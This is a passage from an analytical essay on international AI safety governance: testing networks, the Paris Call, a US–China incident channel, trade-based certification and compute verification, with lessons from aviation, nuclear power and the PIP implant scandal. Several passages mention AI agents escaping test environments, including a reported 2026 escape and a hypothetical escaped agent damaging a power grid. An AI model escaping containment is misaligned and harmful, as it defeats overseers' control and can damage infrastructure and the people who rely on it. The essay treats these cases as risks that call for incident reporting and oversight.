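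Two further exercises in 2025 came closer to real risks. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The other tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking (Australian Government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The United States remains a member, but it is not among the participants listed by NAAIMES for the agent exercise or in Australia's account of the language test.

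In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and make scores comparable. NAAIMES (2026) argues that businesses and governments will need outside evaluators to decide how to adopt AI.

### When one country can accept another's tests

Comparable tests could eventually allow mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates. Developers would then avoid repeating similar tests in every market, and a country with few specialists could rely on testing done by a country with many.

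The network's work on methods matters because two institutes can test the same model and get very different results. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in 5% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt per network would report a success rate of about 5%, while one that allows 20 independent attempts would report that the model eventually broke into about 64% of the networks. Both results are correct, but a government that accepted the first without knowing the method could badly underestimate what the model can do.

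Governments also have to trust one another's testers. If five countries recognise one another's results and one of them tests carelessly, developers have a reason to get their models tested there first. The other four could retest a sample of models each year and suspend recognition if the results differed too much. They would need the same version of each model and enough detail to repeat the tests, but some details are dangerous to share. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible while withholding material such as jailbreak techniques and data on biological weapons.

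For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act lets the EU authorise foreign assessment bodies to do the work of European ones if it has an agreement with their country. For frontier models, governments have mostly worked together without recognising each other's assessments. For example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but each remained free to draw its own conclusions.

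### Treaties and declarations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also report to a conference of the treaty's members on what they have done.

The treaty does less to control frontier developers than its legal status suggests. It applies most directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to other companies or address the risks through other measures. The treaty exempts national security and most research done before a system is used. The United States signed it in September 2024 under President Biden, but a country that signs a treaty without ratifying it is not obliged to carry it out.

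The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 addresses frontier models much more directly, but it is a declaration, not a treaty. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, with others still able to join. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

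| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | United States, China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta |

The Japanese company Sakana AI appears on Canada's list but not on the Dutch one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions although his government did not sign.

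The developers that signed promised they would be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Many laws barely cover this stage, which is when the agents escaped in the summer of 2026. The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't name anyone to decide when that is. The signatories recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country whose authorities have set none.

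Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective, and that it contains no shared limits on risk. Its published versions also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not.

### The United States and China

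The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Paris Call, agreed during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's State Council announced this in almost the same words, except that the American announcement used "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "AI". ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

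An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an agent escaped from a test at an American company and damaged a Chinese electricity grid's computers. Chinese officials might mistake the damage for an attack by the US government and prepare to retaliate. With a working channel, American officials could warn them within hours and send technical details that would help them stop the agent.

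For this to work, officials on both sides would have to agree on what to report, keep someone available at all hours and have the right to demand facts quickly from their own companies. China would also have to believe the message, since a government that had launched an attack deliberately could also call it an accident. Technical evidence that Chinese engineers could check for themselves would help.

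The White House had said that the new dialogue would next meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but the two sides described the talks differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stressed that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released afterwards contained no such agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

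Neither account includes a commitment by either country to limit what its developers build. The talks may still be useful, because officials who already know one another could negotiate faster if a serious incident made both governments want limits.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The enforcement row is the hardest to fill because no world police force can fine a government. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using trade instead, as governments already do in aviation.

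1. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. It might require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres, and forbid data centres to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has passed these laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
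4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
5. To keep its own certificate, each member has to enforce these trade rules.

The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, partly to protect secrets. American inspectors would examine American developers, so an international official would have little chance to copy a training method and pass it to a rival. Small countries without their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

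The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules usually hurts the countries that punish it, so each would rather leave the task to others. Under this scheme, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the market. Enforcement would therefore be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it.

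Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general approach, but countries may attach such provisions mainly to treaties they already intend to obey.

### If a large country stays out

Suppose a country's AI industry earns $30 billion a year in profits from sales to the members. Meeting the standards would cost the industry $20 billion a year in testing, delays and abandoned products. The country would do better to join, because staying out would cost its industry more.

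If a large market that provides half of those profits left the scheme, the country would lose only $15 billion by leaving too, so it would have a reason to go. Its departure would shrink the members' market again, which might persuade a third country to leave. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

A ban would also hurt the members. If the United States stayed out, they would have to give up many of the strongest models and look elsewhere for advanced chips. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites one estimate that put total AI investment at $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. A threat to stop buying American AI might therefore hurt the countries making the threat more than the United States.

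China would pose a different problem, because many of its best models are free to download. Members could forbid their banks and hospitals to use an uncertified model, but customs officers cannot stop people from downloading one, and criminals would ignore the ban. It would also be hard to tell whether engineers had used such a model to design an imported car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls will need further development.

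The scheme also does not cover military AI, so a government could avoid the standards by moving its riskiest project into a defence laboratory while continuing to sell certified civilian products.

Certification therefore looks most useful for stopping smaller countries from becoming havens for careless developers. It could do that even if only one of the two leading powers joined, provided the members' market was large enough. It is much less likely to restrain a leading power that stays out, which is the country its rivals would most want to see restrained.

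### How to check that others keep an agreement

Rivals will limit themselves only if they can tell whether the other side is cheating. Suppose two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without passing certain safety tests. Each would want to know where the other's AI chips were, what they had been used for and whether the tests had been run honestly.

Computing power is the easiest part to check, because training a frontier model takes so much equipment. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months, while a secret site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years. But the secret site could reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which Trager and colleagues give as an example, in a month. Since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing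 power, the limit would probably have to fall over time, which would make cheating harder to detect.

Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of specialised AI chips, each with its own identification number. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 1% of them for a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used for that project. Inspectors could not sample chips that the country had never declared, so the register would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

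Inspectors would also need to know what a chip had been doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep records of the training run. Inspectors could later check whether the recorded training would have produced those snapshots. A developer that had trained a larger model than it admitted would struggle to invent records that matched.

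These methods measure only how much computing power a developer used. Inspectors would have to test the model to learn whether it is safe, and they would face the same difficulties that auditors already face. They would also need other ways to look for hidden sites, such as tracking electricity use, checking satellite images and talking to whistleblowers.

Secrecy makes all of this harder between rivals. Leaving inspections to each country's own regulator protects trade secrets, but the United States would hardly accept a Chinese regulator's word that a Chinese laboratory had obeyed, and China would be just as suspicious of an American one. Foreign inspectors would be more convincing, but they might learn how to build the model. Equipment that both sides have examined could partly solve the problem by reporting only whether a training run stayed within the limit. It would have to be very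 hard to tamper with, because each government would have strong reasons to try.

Finally, the countries would have to agree in advance how to respond to ambiguous evidence. A missing shipment of chips might mean a secret project or a clerical mistake. If the only response is to abandon the agreement, governments may ignore small violations until they become large ones. Smaller steps, such as demanding an explanation and then carrying out an extra inspection, would let them act sooner.

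### Networks, a treaty, the UN or none of these

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argue that it is too early to put AI under a single international body. They would rather expand the existing mix of institutes, standards bodies and groups of governments. If one forum fails or moves slowly, others can continue, and governments can learn from what works. The internet developed in a similar way, without a central authority.

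The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the UN dialogue in Geneva, argues that technical cooperation need not wait for a political agreement. Institutes could start by describing incidents in the same terms and sharing their test methods. The paper also warns that a handful of countries now build, test and govern models that people use everywhere. Regional networks, including those in Africa, could test how models behave in languages and settings that the main institutes overlook.

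A network can start quickly and needs little trust, but its members can ignore its advice. Kerry and colleagues concede that some goals depend on particular countries, and that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

Most of the institutes cannot yet demand access to a model even in their own countries, but supporters of a binding treaty want to give them real authority. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of the development of models above a computing threshold. The network of institutes would supervise audits of the models, their security and how companies manage them, and it could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would address the fear that restraint helps a rival, because everyone would face the same limit. But governments would also have to give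 foreign officials a say over technology that those governments consider vital to their own security.

China has called for rules centred on the UN and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) explains the reasoning, arguing that separate national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, that poorer countries need a say and a share in the benefits, and that export controls and "technological blockades" make cooperation harder. Most of its contributors came from Chinese companies and institutions, but one of its two leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also helped write the certification proposal.

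The UN's near-universal membership is an advantage for rules that should apply everywhere, especially since many countries have no seat in the institutes' network or the G7. China would also benefit from a UN-based system, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. That may make Washington less willing to accept the argument for such a system, though it does not make the argument wrong. A single government could also delay or weaken a rule if every member had to agree to it.

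In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The best case for this position is that rules written too early could hold back useful products and weaken American companies while other countries broke the same rules in secret. Better verification would address the worry about secret violations, but not the objection to regulation itself. The Trump administration has preferred narrow arrangements, such as the incident channel with China, that leave American developers free to continue.

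The United Kingdom hopes to take international norms for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, a group of large economies that works by consensus. Either country could therefore block an agreement, but if one were reached, they could not dismiss it as a deal made in their absence.

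## Have similar institutions made other dangerous industries safer?

Trager and colleagues based their plan for certifying countries partly on civil aviation. Aviation has every kind of institution described so far, and decades of results to judge them by. Flying became far safer under these institutions, but they also let the Boeing 737 MAX, a dangerous aircraft, into service. Nuclear power offers evidence on companies that inspect one another, and a scandal over breast implants shows how a private certifier can fail.

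### How aviation's institutions support one another

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews, airports and accident investigations. It audits countries but cannot fine them, so enforcement depends on governments. The EU, for example, banned the Indonesian airline Lion Air from its airports from 2007 to 2016.

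National authorities also certify aircraft. The manufacturer's home authority approves the design, and each finished aircraft then needs a certificate confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Other countries generally rely on much of the home authority's work, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the full process in each one.

A pilot in the United States who misreads a confusing sign and nearly taxis onto a runway where another aircraft is landing can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally waives any penalty. NASA removes the names and looks for similar reports. The airport can then replace the sign before it causes a fatal accident.

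If the two aircraft collide instead, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order every American operator of that type of aircraft to make them, and other countries usually issue the same order.

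Victims' families can claim compensation before investigators find the cause of a crash. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires the airline to pay proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (about $200,000) per passenger, even if it did nothing wrong. The airline is also liable for losses above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. Airlines must carry insurance, so they should be able to pay, and they can try to recover the money from a manufacturer whose design was at fault.

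### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures risk by passenger deaths per boarding. MIT News' *Study* gives his worldwide figures.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
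| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade, and by the last period it was 39 times lower than in the first. Figures for single years are much less informative. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one Air India crash killed 260 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes.

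Barnett credits technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, but he does not say how much each contributed. Their contributions are hard to separate because institutions affect how quickly technology spreads. For example, after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, Congress required every large airliner in the country to carry equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision.

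Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much institutions add to safety. From 2018 to 2022, airline passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. Airlines around the world buy similar aircraft, so differences in technology can hardly explain such a large gap. Wealth cannot explain all of it either, since a middle group that included India, Brazil and the Philippines did about as well as the best group.

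These comparisons rest on very few crashes, and including the Air India disaster would make the middle group look much worse. The two 737 MAX crashes count against the worst group, which includes Indonesia and Ethiopia, although American engineers and officials were responsible for much of what went wrong. Regulation, training and airline management probably account for a large share of the improvement in air safety, but nobody can reliably estimate how large.

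### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor gave false readings, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, blames both Boeing and the FAA.

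The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, who were supposed to act for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they felt undue pressure. The investigation found that on several occasions important facts did not reach the regulator.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew of this, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
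| 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | A representative agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS and, hours later, Boeing asks to remove it from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed to the removal, but the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
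| 2016 | A representative raises concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The representative did not pass the concerns on to the FAA |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a problem within four seconds, but most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

Some of the failures to disclose information broke no rules, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The investigators concluded that the regulations were inadequate. They also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning it had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing in several cases, including one involving a different Boeing aircraft.

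Incident reporting failed too. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn that using them had saved the flight.

After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

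### What changed after the crashes

In 2020, Congress made it illegal for manufacturers to put undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work. It also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate as much as possible (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

Manufacturers must now disclose all new systems they know of at the start of certification, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. Authorised representatives can speak to FAA officials at any time, and the FAA approves or rejects new representatives. Independent experts also review some designs. This closer checking takes time. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new law significantly prolonged the review of the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, which the FAA certified in August 2026 after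 almost a decade.

Most of these reforms concerned design, but Boeing also had problems in its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from certifying each finished 737 MAX itself. It restored part of this power in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026, after eight months of data that it said showed consistent quality (FAA, 2026).

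The courts did less. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what two employees had told the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in return for a chance to avoid prosecution, but the department later found that the company had broken the agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that a second deal that year required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion, but let the company choose its own compliance consultant and did not require an independent monitor.

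The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, thought this deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but found that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit appeals court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it could not review the merits of his decision to dismiss the case. A company that had misled its regulator could therefore still choose who would check whether it kept its promises to improve.

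### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised that one operator's accident could damage them all.

INPO sends each plant teams that include experienced staff from other operators. They compare the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum, give it an overall score and discuss the results with the company's chief executive. The reports are confidential, which encourages candour, but the industry's mutual insurer can read them. An operator that kept ignoring INPO could lose its membership and then struggle to get insurance. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

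Plants improved a great deal in INPO's first three decades. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of its 1980s level.

These are INPO's own figures, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that its inspections caused the improvement. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, lists self-regulation as only one of four causes, alongside industry leadership, safety culture and supervision on the plant floor. Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% increase in plants' operating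 performance, so the profit motive explains some of the extra output.

The best evidence that INPO made nuclear plants safer comes from individual cases. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described one in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's leadership, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped change the company, but only after the regulator had shut the plant.

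The two bodies together could still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and made recommendations to every American nuclear plant.

### A shared fund and a cap on liability

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, requires two layers of insurance to compensate victims of a nuclear accident. The plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor. The two layers total $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A possible 5% surcharge would raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

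The industry's liability is limited to the fund. If damages exceeded that amount, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the victims might never be fully compensated. Damages from a large accident could easily exceed the fund. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would reach 9.2 trillion yen, or about $60 billion.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears part of the risk without being paid for it. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, of which the industry would pay about $160,000. The other $840,000 is the subsidy. Nobody knows the probability of such an accident, so estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from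 a new reactor.

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power, as a subsidy would. A better defence of the law is that few owners could pay $16 billion alone, so without the law a bad accident might bankrupt the owner and leave victims with less. This justifies the shared fund more than the cap, because Congress could keep the fund and still let victims claim the owner's remaining assets.

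The fund also gives each operator a reason to care how others run their plants. Devanney, an outspoken critic of the NRC, argues that this is why the industry founded INPO. He probably overstates the law's effect, since each reactor's contribution was capped at $5 million in 1979. Fear of losing the whole industry after another accident was a stronger motive. The cap is now $158 million, so the incentive is greater today.

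### The certifier that missed a fraud

A manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body" to sell breast implants in Europe. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that is approved by a government but chosen and paid by the manufacturer. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, in 1997. PIP later filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

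TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and prepare false records. The auditors examined the company's quality system and documents but did not test the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British review found the implants about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that they caused cancer.

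In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to investigate if it had evidence that a product might break the rules. German courts rejected the claim of the woman who brought that case, but a French appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to other victims. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

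The EU now requires notified bodies to inspect makers of such devices without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices. For most of the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as hiring, providers assess their own systems.

### What carries over to AI

AI changes faster than aviation or nuclear power, which weakens these comparisons. An aircraft design may fly for decades, so investigators can spend a year on a crash and still make thousands of later flights safer. Developers often replace an AI model within months, so a certificate that took ten years would be useless, and even a prompt investigation may finish after people have stopped using the model. But investigators can also examine how a company contains its AI agents and responds to warnings, and those practices outlast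 any one model. An independent accident board for AI would therefore be worthwhile, particularly if it could examine the regulator's mistakes too.

AI also has no equivalent of deaths per boarding. There is no consensus on which events to count or whether to divide the total by users, conversations or hours of work. Without such a measure, a government cannot easily tell whether its rules are working.

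For the worst risks, even a good measure of safety would require more accidents than anyone could accept. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives a recent average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which would mean about seven a year. If a new rule halved that number, regulators would probably notice within several years. An AI catastrophe might be so rare that, as with licensed private regulators, a clean record would be weak evidence that a rule had worked.

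Nuclear power is the better guide here. It has had few disasters, so its operators track smaller events such as automatic shutdowns. AI developers could count escapes from test environments, stolen credentials and alerts that staff ignored. These counts would depend on honest reporting, so aviation's practice of keeping learning separate from punishment is worth copying. The Lion Air captain's incomplete report shows why reports should cover what people did to stop an incident as well as what went wrong.

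Peer inspection would be harder to copy. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing their plants to one another. Frontier AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. But there are so few of them that a $15 billion fund like the nuclear industry's would cost six developers $2.5 billion each, enough to make them care about one another's safety. They could hire a shared team of inspectors that kept each company's secrets from the others, though Peach Bottom suggests that the team would need a regulator's backing.

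The failures at Boeing and PIP are the most relevant to AI, because they depended more on companies' incentives than on the technology. Like those companies, AI developers know more than their regulators and work under commercial pressure. If a regulator lets a developer's employees do some of its checking, it should protect those employees from their managers, hear from them directly and be able to take the work back. It should also require the developer to disclose every important change, which Boeing failed to do when it made MCAS more powerful. Outside auditors should arrive unannounced and test the model that customers or staff actually use.

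A regulator could certify a general-purpose AI model for a particular use, such as reading X-rays, or confirm that it passed tests for particular dangers, but it could not honestly certify the model as safe for everything. Aircraft carry people and reactors make electricity, so a regulator can list most of the ways they might fail. The same AI model may write school essays and run a company's servers, which makes its possible failures harder to list.

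## Should one authority run the whole system, or should many overlap?

An American aircraft maker deals with one main safety regulator, the FAA, while an AI developer may have to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, keep its promises to the White House and answer to the European Commission. Many companies would prefer a single national authority in the United States, but others think oversight is safer when several bodies can act independently.

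The best reason for a single authority is that few people can test a frontier model. Suppose 60 specialists are willing to work for federal or state government, and a proper evaluation takes a team of ten. One agency could run six evaluations at once, but if 12 states hired five specialists each, no state could run one. With a single agency, the public also knows whom to blame for a missed danger, no risk falls between two agencies' responsibilities, and developers write one report instead of several. Erdélyi and Goldsmith make a similar case for an international agency, arguing that national rules written separately tend to conflict and that each government has little control over the effects of its rules abroad.

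The main reason for having several authorities is that one may act when another cannot. California's attorney general, for example, used older state laws to sue over the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 probably did not cover. A company that wanted to capture its regulators would also have to win over each of them. And states can try different rules. Illinois added annual audits to California's design, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal law closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Local knowledge matters more for uses of AI than for the models themselves. Officials in Illinois may know how local hospitals use a diagnostic tool, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model could help design a virus.

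### When overlapping authorities work

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making are formally independent but take account of one another.

Reformers in the 1960s thought American cities had too many small police forces. To test that belief, Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis served by small independent forces with similar ones served by the large city force. Residents served by the small forces reported being victims of fewer crimes and rated their police more highly. But later work in 80 metropolitan areas found that some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a larger scale. Testing frontier models may also work better on a larger scale because it resembles laboratory work, whereas handling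 complaints about a hiring tool is closer to local patrol.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, pastures and water supplies that their users managed together. For example, cities and companies near Los Angeles were draining the groundwater they shared, so they negotiated limits for each user, had a court make the limits binding, and relied on a neutral watermaster to report everyone's use.

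The arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing those rules. Monitoring was reliable, penalties grew with repeated violations, and disputes could be settled cheaply. Higher authorities respected the users' right to organise, and in larger systems local bodies were nested inside regional ones.

AI oversight meets only some of these conditions. Frontier developers are few and fairly easy to identify, but monitoring is weak. Ostrom's farmers and fishers also suffered when they ruined the resource, whereas much of the harm from AI falls on people with no say in the rules. Her findings are therefore a better argument for several public authorities that can see one another's work than for self-regulation by companies.

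### Lessons from international agreements

Two articles by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* and *Fragmentation and the Future*, draw on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and find two main arguments for a central international body. It can have more political power than several separate bodies, as the World Trade Organization does, and countries can take part more cheaply, since a small country can send one delegation instead of ten.

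Central institutions are also slow to build and hard to change, so one designed for the wrong problem may last for decades. They struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership, because strict rules keep some countries out.

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can take a proposal to whichever suits them, a practice called forum shopping. This can weaken rules, but it can also let governments reach an agreement that is blocked elsewhere. In 1997, governments that could not get a ban on landmines through the UN's weapons talks agreed one through a separate process. Separate bodies may also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to gases that strongly warm the climate, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016.

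Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended monitoring existing efforts in the meantime to see whether they were organising themselves or proving insufficient. The risk of lock-in also applies within a country, especially if a new national agency replaces state laws before anyone knows whether the agency works.

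### The fight over American state laws

Federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A ceiling preempts stricter state laws.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Maui Now reports the administration's argument that a patchwork of conflicting laws would weaken American innovation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law seven months later. But the threat of losing money may deter poorer states. The GUARDRAILS Act, a bill described in *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz), would cancel the order.

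Only Congress can preempt the laws directly, and its proposals have become narrower in the House but not in the Senate.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium, originally for ten years | Would have blocked most state AI rules; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
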